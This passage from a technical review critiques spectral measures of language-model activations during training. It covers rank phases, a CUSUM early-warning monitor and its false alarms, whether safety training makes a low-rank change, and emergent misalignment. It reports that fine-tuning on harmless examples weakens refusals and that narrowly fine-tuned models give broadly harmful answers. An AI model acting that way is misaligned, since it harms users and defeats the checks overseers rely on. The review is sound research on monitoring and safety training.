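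Sampling bias is too small to explain this pattern. With 15,000 independent rows in 4,096 dimensions, the estimate for a flat spectrum would be about 13% too low, but the rank at least doubled. The phases also persisted when Li and colleagues varied the number and length of the texts, changed the dataset and looked at other layers.

The link between these phases and a model's abilities is less clear. On trivia questions, the models' predictions were closest to simple phrase statistics from the training data late in the expansion, while accuracy rose mostly during the contraction. Accuracy on science questions was higher at checkpoints with lower rank, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.89 in six models. Garrido and colleagues had found the opposite in vision, where higher rank usually came with better performance. But the p-values reported for the science questions treat checkpoints as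 independent. For Pythia 1B, the correlation of −0.76 has a p-value of 0.0001, which would be right for 20 separate models but not for 20 checkpoints of one run. Any measure that drifts downwards during training will correlate negatively with rising accuracy, even if the two are unrelated.

Li and colleagues also deleted directions from the activations. Keeping only the top ten reduced Pythia 1B's accuracy on the science questions from 84% to 23%, about chance for four answer choices. Removing only those ten left accuracy at 85%. They take this as support for measures that use the full spectrum, but they don't report the same test with ten random directions, which might give similar results. The 85% result also counts against the effective rank as a guide to ability, because removing the dominant directions normally changes the rank a lot, yet accuracy barely changed.

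One proposed explanation for the phases comes from a small linear model trained with the same kind of loss as a language model. Its rank grew and then shrank when some classes were more common than others and there were fewer feature dimensions than classes. Removing either condition, or switching to a squared-error loss, eliminated the contraction. These altered versions are good null models for the proposed mechanism, but only in the linear model.

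*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar expansion and compression in OLMo 2 7B, using a different entropy measure and three sets of text. Li and colleagues studied the same model, so this confirms their measurement but doesn't add another training run. *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad, 2026) followed two other runs. Between the first and last checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, accuracy on knowledge questions doubled from near chance, but the effective rank, expressed as a fraction, rose only from 0.70 to 0.72. In Apertus 8B it stayed between 0.64 and 0.67. This is weak evidence against a late contraction, because the study used only 160 prompts per category in each block of examples, and comparing the first and last checkpoints can miss a rise and fall in between.

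### Post-training

The claim that fine-tuning expands representations and reinforcement learning compresses them comes from a single sequence of checkpoints. Li and colleagues measured Tülu 3.1, an open post-training recipe applied to Llama 3.1 8B. Effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning and again during DPO, then fell steadily during RLVR.

They suggest that the rise during supervised fine-tuning reflects memorised instructions. To test this, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B from earlier and later pretraining checkpoints, with five seeds. Later checkpoints fitted the fine-tuning data better but did no better, or slightly worse, on a second instruction dataset. However, this experiment varied the amount of pretraining rather than the change in rank during fine-tuning, so it doesn't test the explanation directly.

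For DPO, they point out that its loss has the same form as a contrastive loss with one negative example, and that contrastive training raises the rank of vision models. The algebra is correct, but it would hold for any logistic loss on pairs. Contrastive losses in vision act on the representations themselves, while DPO acts on the probabilities of two responses, so DPO is not guaranteed to spread out the activations.

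They link the fall during RLVR to a loss of variety in the model's answers. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model solved more competition maths problems than the DPO model when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. This is consistent with the model having settled on fewer approaches. But rank and variety both declined over the same run, and any two quantities that change steadily with training will be correlated.

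The robustness checks on sample size and dataset did not cover the post-training checkpoints, and the null models from the previous section are also missing. A second run of each stage would show how much the curves vary by chance. Attributing the DPO rise to preferences would require a run with scrambled preferences, like Altaf's. For RLVR, natural controls would be training with random rewards and training for an equal number of further supervised steps. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational.

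Later measurements conflict with the proposed directions. Wang's healthy fine-tune of Qwen3-0.6B lowered the effective rank, whereas supervised fine-tuning had raised it in Llama. The two studies differ in model size, data and choice of tokens, any of which could explain the different results.

Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran the closest independent test for reinforcement learning in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*. They trained Qwen3-VL, an open model that reads text and images, to operate simple web pages using GRPO, a common form of RLVR that compares several attempts at the same task. On tasks with room for improvement, the best run of the 4-billion-parameter model raised its success rate from 20% to 42%, while the effective rank near the last layer went from 6.9 to 7.1. Successful reinforcement learning didn't compress the representation in this case, though the comparison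 uses only one checkpoint from before training and one from after.

On tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model had mostly learned already, raising the learning rate did harm in two different ways:

| Learning rate | Success rate | Late-layer effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 49% | about 9 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 33% | near 1 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% | 9 or higher |

Gan and colleagues conclude that rank tracks ability at this size but not in their 8-billion-parameter model, where rank fell to about 2 while the most likely next token stayed the same in at least 78% of cases. The last row contradicts their conclusion about the smaller model, since the runs that lost all ability kept their rank. An effective rank of 9 also means that a few directions already hold most of the variance, so growth in variance along one direction could explain the drop to 1, much as a massive activation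 would.

### Damage that raises the rank

Wang tested whether damage lowers the rank, as vision researchers assume, by fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B for 1,000 steps in four ways, with three seeds each. The healthy version uses the whole Dolly dataset at a normal learning rate. Of the other three, one uses a single category of Dolly questions, one uses a learning rate 15 times higher with no warm-up, and one uses eight examples repeated about 500 times each. Wang measured activations and held-out loss on the same 256 Dolly texts throughout, none of which appeared in any of the training data.

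| Training | Held-out loss | Centred RankMe | Entropy effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.53 | 813 | 175 |
| One category | 2.59 | 816 | 179 |
| 15 times the learning rate | 3.15 | below healthy | 183 |
| Eight repeated examples | 4.43 | 878 | 329 |

Repeating eight examples did by far the most damage, yet it gave the highest rank on both measures in all three seeds. Choosing models by high rank would therefore have selected the worst ones. The excessive learning rate lowered centred RankMe by 3.6 standard deviations, consistent with the usual interpretation that a lower rank indicates a worse model. It appeared to raise the entropy effective rank, but variation between seeds could explain the increase.

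The extra rank came from variance spreading more evenly across directions. During training on the eight examples, the largest eigenvalue fell from 85 to 75 while the total variance rose from 650 to 820, so the leading direction's share dropped from 13% to 9%. The activations also had less in common with each other. Wang scales every token vector to a squared length of 1,024, so the total variance and the squared length of the mean vector add up to 1,024. The squared length of the mean must have fallen from about 374 to 204. Wang calls these changes dispersion and leaves their cause open.

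One replicated counterexample refutes the general rule that damage lowers rank. It doesn't establish the opposite rule, and Wang reports the inversion in only one of the damaging modes. A significant change in rank can also accompany little damage. In the model trained on one category, centred RankMe differed from the healthy value by 4.2 standard deviations, but loss was only 2% worse.

### Centring can reverse the sign

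In a second set of runs, branched from healthy checkpoints, the high learning rate changed centred RankMe by −4.7, −6.7 and −16.4 in the three seeds. It changed the original, uncentred RankMe by +14.4, +10.5 and −1.5. Two researchers could therefore measure "RankMe" on the same activations and report changes in opposite directions.

A shrinking mean vector probably explains the difference. Uncentred RankMe includes the mean as a direction, so it rises when the mean shrinks relative to the other directions. Suppose the mean contributes a singular value of 10 and the centred data have singular values of 2, 1, 1 and 1. If training halves the mean's value to 5 and raises the largest centred value from 2 to 3, centred RankMe falls from 3.8 to 3.5 because the centred values are less even, while uncentred RankMe rises from 2.9 to 3.9 because the mean is less dominant.

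Wang's data fit this account. The average cosine similarity between tokens, which falls when the mean shrinks, ended below its healthy value in every altered training mode. It was the only measure that moved in the same direction each time. In a vision model, collapse would make representations more similar, so even this measure would rise instead of fall.

### Testing for early warning

Because the direction varies, Wang also tested an alarm that responds to both rises and falls. For each of three seeds, a model first trains normally for 300 steps. Four branches of 600 steps then start from the saved model and optimiser. One continues normally, one uses the high learning rate, one repeats eight examples, and one switches to school maths problems at eight times the normal rate. The branches share a starting point because an alarm should detect a change within a run. If the runs differed from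 step 0, the test would only show that the alarm can distinguish two kinds of run.

Wang measures five quantities every ten steps: centred RankMe, the entropy effective rank, the 95% threshold rank, the average cosine similarity between tokens, and a measure of how far the spectrum is from flat. To test the branches of one seed, the healthy branches of the other two supply each quantity's normal mean and standard deviation. Each new measurement becomes a score z, its distance from that mean in standard deviations, and the alarm keeps a running total:

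$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

This is a cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. If z fluctuates around zero, the total keeps returning to zero, but if z stays at 2, the total grows by 1.5 at each measurement until it crosses the threshold. The threshold is also set from the other two seeds. A second total, with the sign of z reversed, detects falls, so five quantities require ten totals. The alarm is raised when any total crosses its threshold. The held-out loss has a simpler rule, which raises an alarm when the loss reaches three standard deviations above its healthy mean, based on the same calibration runs.

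Rotating the held-out seed gives nine tests on damaged branches. A positive lead means that the spectral alarm came first.

| Branch | Spectral alarm (steps after the split) | Loss alarm | Lead in each seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High learning rate | 10–20 | 10 | 0, −10, −10 |
| Eight repeated examples | 20–30 | 20–30 | +10, −10, 0 |
| Maths problems | 20–60 | 10 | −10, −20, −50 |

The spectral alarm detected all nine damaged branches within 60 steps. An alarm based only on falling centred RankMe would have missed the repeated examples. But the spectral alarm came before the loss alarm only once, by one measurement interval, and came later six times. The probe contains about 31,000 tokens, so the average loss is very precise and a rise of about 0.03 is enough to trigger the loss alarm.

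One lead in nine tests is weaker evidence against early warning than it appears, because six of the tests could not have shown a lead. In those six, from the high-learning-rate and maths branches, the loss crossed its threshold at step 10, the first measurement after the split, so no alarm could have come earlier. In the other three, the spectral alarm came before the loss alarm once, at the same time once and later once. Measuring every step, or causing damage more gradually, would give a fairer test.

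In the maths branches, both alarms came well before serious damage. The loss took 190 to 220 steps to rise 0.30 above that of the healthy branch, at least 130 steps after the spectral alarm. A developer could have stopped the run in time using either signal, but the loss was quicker and simpler. Stopping might not have been right, though, because these branches were learning what they were meant to learn. Their loss on new maths problems fell from 1.40 to 1.10, while their loss on Dolly rose from 2.58 to 2.98.

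The test also favours held-out loss, because it defines damage as a rise in that loss and then compares the spectrum with it. The loss would not have this advantage if the damage were a change in behaviour that barely affected next-token prediction, such as a new tendency to deceive. Wang's experiment doesn't cover that case, and all of its evidence comes from one small model. It does show that, for ordinary training failures, a proposed spectral monitor has to do better than held-out loss, which takes very little compute.

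### Why two healthy runs can't certify an alarm

The alarm also went off in all three held-out healthy branches, at steps 60, 460 and 450. The earliest false alarm and the slowest detection of real damage came equally soon after the split.

Small differences between seeds were enough to cause this. In the first case, centred RankMe was 814.2 at the split, while the two calibration seeds had 812.9 and 813.1. The difference is only about 0.15%, but measurements within a run vary so little that it amounts to 2.4 standard deviations. A constant z of 2.4 adds 1.9 to the CUSUM total at each measurement, so the total reaches about 12 after six or seven. Wang's thresholds ranged from 12 to 20, and this alarm came at step 60. The CUSUM worked as designed, but it was scaled to the variation within runs, when the relevant variation was between runs.

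After seeing these results, Wang tried measuring each quantity's change since the split, which removes constant differences between seeds. One false alarm disappeared, and the other two came at steps 140 and 240. All the true detections still came within 60 steps, so timing may help separate them from false alarms, but this would need to be confirmed on new runs.

A better scale wouldn't solve the calibration problem. The simplest way to keep the overall false-alarm rate below 5% with ten totals is to allow each total a rate of 0.5%. Two calibration runs are too few to check this, because the observed rate for each total can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Even if neither run raises an alarm, the true rate could be as high as 78% at the usual 95% confidence, since at that rate both runs would still be clean about one time in twenty.

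If the alarm threshold is set just above the highest total in two healthy runs, a third healthy run has a one-in-three chance of exceeding it, since any of the three is equally likely to be the highest. With 12 independent totals, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (2/3)¹², or 99%. Wang simulated 12 independent measures with two calibration runs and found a false alarm in 98.5% of new healthy runs, so three false alarms in three real runs are unsurprising.

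More healthy runs would fix this, and certifying the whole alarm takes fewer runs than certifying each total separately. If the thresholds are fixed in advance and 59 new healthy runs raise no alarm, we can be 95% confident that the overall false-alarm rate is below 5%. Showing with the same confidence that a single total's rate is below 0.5% would take 598 runs. Wang reports about 22 minutes for a 1,000-step run on one consumer graphics card, so 59 runs would take less than a day. For a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, 59 extra training runs are infeasible, and a developer would have to show that thresholds from small models also work at that scale.

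### Other early-warning claims

*Monitoring Neural Training with Topology* (Kalinowski, 2026) reports an earlier warning from a different kind of measure, an index that tracks loops and connected groups in a network of neighbouring embeddings. Kalinowski tested it on small text encoders as they learned to judge sentence similarity. In two of the three encoders, the index rose about four to five epochs before performance dropped, and on average it reacted 1.4 epochs before IsoScore, the rescaled PR. Results for the third encoder were less consistent.

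This evidence consists of correlations between the index and later performance, which is much weaker than evidence that an alarm with a fixed threshold works. Two smooth trends can correlate at many delays. Kalinowski also standardises each component within its run, which normally requires the mean and standard deviation of the finished run. A developer watching at epoch 5 wouldn't have those yet. As Wang points out, the study doesn't evaluate a calibrated stopping rule, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

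*SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an early-warning system for model collapse, the loss of variety that can follow when models train repeatedly on model-written text. The system tracks the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues and treats a sharp fall as the sign of collapse. This is reasonable if the embeddings represent generated text, because the embeddings of repetitive text do contract. But an alarm triggered only by contraction would be unsuitable for detecting damage like that from Wang's repeated examples.

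Their correction for sample size also works only when n is much larger than d. They subtract d·ln n and expect the remainder to stay constant for a healthy model. For Gaussian data with mean zero and more rows than dimensions, it is too low by about

$$d\left[1-\left(\frac{n}{d}-1\right)\ln\frac{n}{n-d}\right]$$

whatever the true spectrum. With 768 dimensions, increasing the sample from 1,536 texts to 7,680 would raise the corrected value by about 196, as if every variance had grown by 29%. A switch to a smaller sample would look like collapse.

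*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, using ordinary training logs from a benchmark of 682 real runs. Language models and statistical forecasters received the first 20% of a run's loss or reward curve, and the language models also received the run's settings and code. No method could reliably predict which runs would fail. The test did not use spectra, so it leaves open whether activations contain an earlier signal. A collection of that size with saved activations would be a far better test than nine branches of one small model.

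### Describing how a run is failing

The spectrum may still help identify the cause of a problem after the loss has risen. The loss rose in all three of Wang's damaged branches, but centred RankMe initially rose in the branch with repeated examples and fell in the other two. A developer who saw the loss and the rank rise together would have a reason to check for duplicated data before changing the learning rate.

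The direction depended on when the measurement was taken, though. In the maths branches, centred RankMe fell at first in two of the three seeds, but by step 600 it was above its starting value in all three. Measuring only at the end would have shown a rise, as with repeated examples, though a much smaller one (about 4, against 65 to 74). A fall also didn't distinguish an excessive learning rate from successful training on a new subject, whereas the loss on maths problems distinguished the two immediately.

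A developer also can't assume that the same patterns apply to another model. In Gan and colleagues' experiment, a high learning rate reduced the rank to almost 1, while an even higher one left the rank intact but destroyed the model's ability to act. Before using the spectrum for diagnosis, a developer would need to deliberately cause the common failures in a similar model, with several seeds, and record how each measure changes over time.

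## Does safety training make a low-rank change?

Existing measurements don't show that safety training makes a distinctively low-rank change. Much of the apparent low rank comes from one average shift that harmless prompts share, and prompts unrelated to safety also give low ranks.

The studies behind the claim mostly measure the spectrum of a change, whereas the measures in the previous section describe the activations themselves. Researchers run the same prompts through a model before and after training and subtract one activation matrix from the other, so each row shows how training moved one activation. If every activation moved along the same line, the difference would have rank 1. The two kinds of spectrum can give completely different results. For example, if training rotated all the activations together, their PR would stay the same, but the change could have full rank.

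If safety training makes a low-rank change, a developer could inspect a dozen directions instead of thousands and check whether later training had left them intact. But such a change might also be easy to undo. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples badly weakened the refusals of two models, and that ten safety examples then restored them. This is consistent with a low-rank change, but behaviour can be easy to alter even if it doesn't depend on one, so the rank of the change needs to be measured directly.

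### The safety residual space

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to handle jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. They used 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless prompts. At each layer they then looked for the affine map that best predicts an activation after training from the same activation before it:

$$x_{\text{after}} \approx Wx_{\text{before}} + b$$

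If training changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, so they use the singular values of W − I to find the leading directions of change. They call the space of these changes the safety residual space. Their "effective rank" is a threshold rank, computed at several cut-offs.

After supervised training, the rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. After DPO, it kept rising through the last layer. Pan and colleagues conclude that the change is approximately low-rank, though they focus mainly on the directions after the first, some of which respond to particular jailbreak styles such as fictional settings.

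These ranks are hard to interpret. Each row of W has 4,096 unknown entries, but one activation per prompt gives only 2,600 equations to determine them. Infinitely many matrices fit the data perfectly, so the rank depends partly on which one the fitting procedure returns.

The training task may also explain the rank of 1 at the last layer. In the supervised run, the model learned to label each prompt "safe" or "unsafe". Learning any two-way label could push the final activations along a single line. Training the model to sort prompts into two harmless topics would be a natural control. The starting model had already had safety training, so the experiment measures only the change from additional training.

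Pan and colleagues also offer a proof that every direction in the space helps the training objective, but the proof doesn't rule out directions that have nothing to do with safety. They argue that a converged model can't contain a useless direction, because one could remove it without affecting performance. But removing it would leave the objective unchanged, so a model can converge with useless directions still in place.

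Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, use the same matrix W to study how safety is lost. Their method ranks ordinary training examples by how much they are likely to weaken refusals. They fine-tuned three models on the 1,000 riskiest examples and separately on the 1,000 safest. On 400 harmful prompts, W had a higher entropy effective rank after fine-tuning on the risky examples, especially in deeper layers. The researchers interpret the higher rank as a sign of more varied directions that compromise safety.

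The two training sets differ in length and format as well as risk. In Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, the riskiest answers for Llama 3 averaged 354 tokens and the safest averaged 47. Each set had 1,000 answers, and 516 of the riskiest were point-by-point lists, compared with 4 of the safest. Training on seven times as much text could easily produce a more varied change by itself. Attributing the higher rank to lost safety would require comparing two training sets whose answers have the same length and format but affect refusals differently.

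### Matching the chat template

When researchers compare a base model with its released, safety-trained version, they normally give the released model its prompts inside a chat template and the base model plain text, so the inputs differ as well as the models. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura measured how much this difference in format affects the comparison for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using 200 harmful requests, 200 harmless factual questions and the activation at each prompt's last token.

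The table gives the number of directions that hold 95% of the change on the harmful requests, averaged over layers. Only the last row's spectrum is computed from centred differences.

| Change measured | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model with template, minus base model on plain text | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| Released minus base, both with template | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Released model with template, minus the same model without | 54 | 60 | 40 |
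| Both with template, minus the average change on harmless prompts | 41 | 43 | 60 |
| Both with template, centred | 78 | 76 | 80 |

Giving both models the template lowers the rank by a factor of 3.9 in Llama, 2.0 in Gemma and 2.2 in Qwen. A likely reason is that plain prompts end in many different words, while prompts in a template all end in the same marker. The unmatched comparison therefore includes variation between final words. The third row supports this explanation, since adding the template to a single model, without any difference in training, produces a change of 40 to 60 directions.

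Templates distort some comparisons less. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) compares how well base and instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models agree with a reference ordering of answers. The chat template greatly increased the measured margin for two of the instruction-tuned models, but the instruction-tuned model scored higher than the base model at every size, with or without the template.

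Even with matched templates, the released model has learned what the template's markers mean and the base model probably hasn't. The remaining change therefore still includes learning the chat format, along with everything else the developer taught the model after pretraining, such as following instructions and adopting a certain tone. None of the ranks in the table isolates safety training. Comparing the released model with a matched control, one given the same post-training without the safety data, would come much closer.

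### One average shift

With matched templates, 12 to 17 directions hold 95% of the change. Centring raises this to between 76 and 80.

The gap arises because most of the change is the same for every prompt. If training adds one fixed vector to every activation, the uncentred change has rank 1, whatever that vector represents. It could reflect caution, a friendlier tone or a response to the marker at the end of the template. In the middle layers of Llama and Gemma, a single direction reaches an 80% cut-off. If this direction holds 85% of the total, reaching 95% requires only two thirds of what remains, so the threshold rank leaves out much of the variation between prompts.

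Harmless prompts share a large part of this average shift. Subtracting the average change on harmless questions raises the rank to between 41 and 60, which for Gemma and Qwen is higher than in the original, unmatched comparison. If the shift occurred only on harmful requests, the subtraction would leave it in place and the rank would stay low. Depending on the correction, one could report that post-training moved Qwen along 16, 60 or 80 directions.

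Nakamura therefore recommends matching the template to correct the rank, and subtracting the harmless average to find the direction specific to safety. As evidence for the subtraction, Nakamura compares the leading direction with the "refusal direction" from earlier work, which is the difference between a released model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The cosine between the two directions was between 0.18 and 0.39 before the subtraction, and rose to 0.77 in Llama, 0.86 in Gemma and 0.50 in Qwen after it.

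Some of this agreement follows from the arithmetic. Write ā for the released model's average activation and b̄ for the base model's. After the subtraction, the average row of the difference matrix is

$$(\bar a_{\text{harmful}}-\bar a_{\text{harmless}})-(\bar b_{\text{harmful}}-\bar b_{\text{harmless}})$$

The first bracket is the refusal direction. A large average row tends to set the leading direction of an uncentred matrix, so a high cosine is likely unless the base model's bracket cancels most of the first. The result shows that post-training enlarged or redirected the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, but it does not independently rediscover the refusal direction.

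The leading directions also affected refusals more than random directions did, but those with higher variance did not always have larger causal effects.

### What 200 prompts can establish

With 200 prompts, the 95% threshold rank can be at most 190. Pure noise with equal variance in all 4,096 dimensions would give about 184 by the Marchenko–Pastur law. The centred values of 76 to 80 are far below that, so the change is more concentrated than such noise. Sampling tends to lower a threshold rank, so the true values are probably higher than 80, and a dozen directions cannot capture 95% of the variance that remains after the average shift is removed.

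However, the data give no useful upper limit. Two invented spectra with d = 4,096 show why. In the first, 98 directions have equal variance and the rest have none. In the second, ten equal directions hold 90.7% of the variance and the other 4,086 share the remaining 9.3% equally.

| Centred 95% threshold rank | 98 equal directions | 10 strong directions and 4,086 weak ones |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts | about 60 | about 41 |
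| 200 prompts | about 77 | about 77 |
| 2,000 prompts | about 91 | about 450 |
| True value | 94 | about 1,900 |

At 200 prompts, threshold rank cannot distinguish the two spectra, and both agree with the published figures. Recomputing the centred rank on random halves of the prompts would help to separate them. The PR would separate them without any new data. Its naive values would be about 66 for the first spectrum and 11 for the second, and the small-sample correction would raise these to 98 and 12.

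The levelling off that Nakamura found with more prompts applies only to the uncentred rank, which would be expected to level off if one large average shift determines most of its value. The test provides little evidence about the variation between prompts, which is much harder to estimate.

The averages also hide wide variation between layers. With matched templates, Qwen's uncentred rank averaged 16 over the whole model, but it was 5 at layer 13, 19 at layer 18 and 49 at layer 24.

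### Unrelated concepts have low rank too

Low rank would be a useful sign of safety training only if other content gave clearly higher ranks. Nakamura repeated the matched-template measurement in Llama and Gemma for two unrelated contrasts, English versus French and questions versus statements. Both had higher ranks than harmful requests, at 32 to 35 against 12 in Llama and 31 to 37 against 17 in Gemma. All of these ranks are tiny compared with the thousands of dimensions available.

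The results for harmless factual questions support the same conclusion. The change on these questions had a rank of about 24 in Llama, 34 in Gemma and 18 in Qwen. Qwen's rank for harmful requests was almost the same, at 16.

The remaining gap might also come from how similar the responses are, rather than from safety. Harmful requests all call for similar refusals, whereas ordinary questions call for many different answers. More uniform responses would make the average shift a larger part of the total and so lower the uncentred rank. Centring every set before comparing them would remove this effect, and a set of harmless prompts that all call for one stock reply would test it directly.

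### Safety directions in the weights

Safety training could also make a low-rank change to the weights, which would be more useful to a developer. If safety training occupied its own subspace of the weights, later fine-tuning could avoid that subspace and leave safety intact. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

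They compared the weight changes from several kinds of training: alignment or safety tuning, fine-tuning on maths problems, and fine-tuning on harmful answers. For each change they kept the leading directions that hold a chosen share of its squared size. With orthonormal bases Q₁ and Q₂ for two such subspaces, of dimensions k₁ and k₂, the overlap is

$$\frac{\|Q_1^{\top}Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)}$$

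The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. The numerator adds up k₁k₂ squared cosines, each of which averages 1/d for random directions, so the expected overlap of random subspaces is max(k₁, k₂)/d. This baseline matters for large subspaces. In 4,096 dimensions, unrelated subspaces of 100 and 400 directions would have an overlap of about 0.1.

Every pair of changes overlapped more than random subspaces would. The largest overlap was between maths and harmful fine-tuning for the aligned models, and between maths and safety for models with only safety tuning. If safety had its own subspace, one might expect the largest overlap to be between safety training and harmful fine-tuning, since harmful fine-tuning damages what safety training builds. In a separate test, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned on data that mixed harmful answers with maths, then filtered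 the resulting weight change to try to remove the effect of the harmful answers. Both harmfulness and maths ability fell, so the filter didn't isolate the harmful part.

They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning. The overlaps are good evidence against the subspaces they tested, but don't support the stronger claim that safety is "not linearly distinct". Two clouds of points can have the same principal directions, and so completely overlapping subspaces, even when a linear classifier can separate them without error. The overlap also doesn't depend on sign, so a weight change and its exact reverse have an overlap of 1, although one might add safety and the other remove it.

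The same limits apply to their test on activations, which used 5,000 prompts from each of three sets. The two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with maths problems. All the overlaps exceeded the random baseline, but those between any two collections of English text probably would too. The method also doesn't centre the activations, so a large average vector common to all prompts could produce a high overlap by itself.

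*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) seems to suggest the opposite. It reports that safety training with LoRA adapters changes the weights in directions almost perpendicular to the model's existing ones, with a similarity usually below 0.1, against more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning. The similarity is the largest cosine between two sets of directions. Random directions in a large space are also almost perpendicular, and with 16 directions in each set and 4,096 dimensions, chance alone would give about 0.05. A value below 0.1 may therefore show only that the adapter didn't reuse the model's main directions. The paper also compares the safety changes with the original weights rather than with the changes that useful training makes, so its result doesn't contradict the overlaps between maths and safety.

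Researchers can also impose a separation instead of looking for one. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) estimates a small subspace from the gradients for general abilities, then removes the part of each safety update that lies in it. If the method preserves those abilities, it would show that safety training can avoid that subspace, though ordinary safety training may not.

### Rank 8 for safety, rank 11 for science

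Guo and colleagues measured a third kind of spectrum, based on gradients. A gradient describes how a small change to each weight would affect the log-probability of a target answer. Averaging the products of these gradients over N examples gives the empirical Fisher matrix:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top}$$

The matrix's large eigenvalues correspond to directions in which small weight changes would affect the answers most. If a few directions dominated for safety, that might explain why unrelated fine-tuning can damage refusals so quickly.

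The safety set had 100 harmful prompts with refusals as targets, and the science set had 100 science questions with the correct answers as targets. The largest eigenvalue accounted for 49% of the sum of the 64 largest for safety and 27% for science. The five largest accounted for 66% and 52%. Counting the eigenvalues above a standard cut-off gave an estimated rank of 8 for safety and 11 for science.

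Both ranks are low, so this comparison, like the one with French, makes low rank look normal. The larger gap in the leading share may come from the targets. Refusals tend to use similar wording, while answers to science questions differ, and similar targets should produce similar gradients. For N gradients of equal length with an average cosine of c̄ between pairs, the leading eigenvalue's share is at least

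$$\frac{1}{N}+\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\bar c$$

An average cosine of 0.49 between the refusal gradients would be enough to produce a 49% share. The Fisher matrix is uncentred, so an average gradient shared by all the examples counts as a direction, just as the average shift did in Nakamura's measurements. The experiment again lacks a control using a harmless task with one stock reply.

Guo and colleagues also found that safety training reduced the largest eigenvalues by about a factor of 100 in most layers, which they describe as flattening the safety geometry. But gradients generally shrink once a model gives the target answers a high probability, which is what training on refusals is meant to achieve. After subsequent harmless fine-tuning, the last layer's sensitivity rose 11-fold for safety but only 1.2-fold for science. This more distinctive result is evidence about where refusals become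 fragile, and it doesn't depend on the safety change having low rank.

The paper by Ponkshe and colleagues is cited among the studies showing that safety occupies a very low-dimensional subspace, but it argues against a distinct safety subspace. Both sets of results can hold if a few weight directions strongly affect refusals and also strongly affect other abilities.

### Similar activations, different features

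The last comparison suggests that ordinary geometric measures may miss much of what fine-tuning changes. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on refusals, maths, logical inference and tool use, then compared activations before and after training, both directly and through a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary of about 262,000. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as program code or apologies.

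The cosines below are for layer 22 of 26. The last two columns give the leading direction's share of the change's variance after centring.

| Training | Cosine of activations | Cosine of features | Leading share, layer 7 | Leading share, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.980 | 0.707 | 89% | 20% |
| Maths | 0.968 | 0.708 | 68% | 17% |
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 | 79% | 33% |
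| Tool use (50 examples) | 0.976 | 0.873 | 75% | 18% |

After refusal training, the activations look almost unchanged, but the features have changed considerably. The same is true after training on maths, and training on logical inference changed the features even more. The gap between the activation and feature cosines is therefore not specific to safety training. Concentration is not specific to it either, because the refusal run has the largest leading share at layer 7 but only the second largest at layer 22.

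A cosine of 0.98 also allows a larger change than it seems to, since the perpendicular change can be 20% as long as the original vector. If activations share a large average, a change of that size could replace most of what distinguishes one prompt from another. For example, if the average has length 10 and the part specific to each prompt has length 1, replacing every specific part with an unrelated one would still leave a cosine of 0.99.

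The feature cosine may err in the other direction and exaggerate the change. The autoencoder sets a feature to zero below a threshold, so a small change in an activation can switch features on or off. It also learned its dictionary before the fine-tuning, so it may describe the new activations less well. Chopra argues that any change in the features must reflect a real change in the model. This is true because the autoencoder stays fixed, but we still need to know how large a change would be remarkable. Adding random noise to the original activations, equal in size to the change from fine-tuning, would provide a baseline.

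Chopra's evidence that safety training is unusual is that refusal training disrupted more features at layer 7 (30) than at layer 22 (10). No other task had more at the earlier layer than at the later one. But the procedure selects ten features for each direction it flags as an outlier, so these counts reflect only three flagged directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, in a single small model. Repeated runs of each task would show how often harmless training gives the same pattern.

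## Does misalignment have a spectral signature?

No published measurement shows that misalignment has a distinctive effect on the spectrum. There is good evidence that separately trained misaligned models share an internal direction, but the PR and the effective rank do not depend on direction.

Emergent misalignment is the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow narrowly harmful fine-tuning. Papers on its geometry make three claims that are easy to confuse: misalignment occupies only a few dimensions, different misaligned models share a direction, and a sharp internal transition marks the onset of misalignment. Only the first concerns the spectrum.

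### Ten components with 60–70% of the variance

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, make the low-dimension claim most directly. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, an open model that reads text and images, on 1,500 face photographs paired with racially stereotyped answers. The model then gave harmful answers to ordinary questions about unrelated pictures. They computed the singular values of 2,560 final-token activations from the fine-tuned model, and the top ten components held 60–70% of the sum of squares. They conclude that the harmful behaviour lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

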